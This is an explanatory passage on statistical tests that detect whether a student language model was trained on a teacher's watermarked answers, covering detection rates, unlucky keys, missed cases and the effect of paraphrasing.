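The test requires the secret key, so only the teacher's owner, or someone the owner authorises, can run it. It requires only text from the suspect, in this case answers to about 1,900 questions. A suspect counts as unrelated if its answers contain no information about the key.

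The team trained 1,200 students, spread over 24 base models, on a teacher's watermarked solutions to math problems. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token, compared with 29% for the best earlier method. When the watermark depended on three preceding tokens, the test detected 45% of a matching set of students, compared with 1.3% for the best earlier method. Most of the students the test missed had learned little math from the teacher.

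### When the real key is an unlucky one

The false-positive rate is guaranteed only on average over random keys, but an owner uses the same key for every suspect. Chang and colleagues therefore tried each of the 1,000 keys on the 43 unmarked models, running each model at three settings for how randomly it chooses words. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the median key wrongly flagged 4.3% of these 129 cases. The worst key flagged between 23.4% and 26.2%, depending on the type of watermark.

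Some of this excess is luck. Among 1,000 keys with a true rate of 5%, the worst could be expected to flag up to about 13.5% of 129 independent cases by chance. Three runs of the same model are probably not independent, so luck may explain more of the excess than that figure suggests. Still, some keys probably have a real problem.

In the earlier example, the prior probability of distillation was 20%. At the 5% level, the test detects 92% of students when the watermark depends on one token. A positive result then raises the probability of distillation to about 82% with a well-calibrated key, but only to about 50% with a key that flags 23.4% of unrelated models. Owners can reduce the risk of a false accusation by first testing their key on many unrelated models.

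### What a negative result leaves open

A planted mark may also be missing from the answers an investigator collects. Chang and colleagues tested 100 students at a false-positive rate of 1%, using the watermark that is easiest to detect. The test flagged all 100 on new problems from the math collection they had trained on, but only 14 on grade-school math, 5 on programming and 1 on general conversation, which is the number expected by chance. A student with no detectable mark in conversation may therefore still have learned its math from the teacher.

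Detection also depends on how much of the student's training text came from the teacher. With the watermark that is hardest to detect, the test did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training examples had the mark, but it detected over 90% of students when three-quarters did. This makes a positive result more convincing, since a few watermarked answers picked up from public web pages probably wouldn't cause one. But the test could miss a developer that used a rival's answers for a small part of its training.

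Both teams found that paraphrasing the training data weakened their signal. The watermark is in the choice of particular tokens, and Chen and Du's test also depends on how well a model predicts the teacher's exact wording. A paraphrase keeps the reasoning, so a student can still learn from it, but changes much of the wording that the tests rely on. Developers rewrite training text for ordinary reasons too, such as removing errors or making the format consistent.

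In Chen and Du's experiment, the student models trained on paraphrased text scored between the distilled and independent groups. The test still flagged all of them at the 5% level, but their scores no longer resembled those of the distilled shadow models. When the researchers replaced those shadow models with ones also trained on paraphrases, the two groups separated cleanly again. The comparison models therefore need to reproduce the suspected copying method, including whatever the developer did to the text before training on it, which an outsider usually has to guess.
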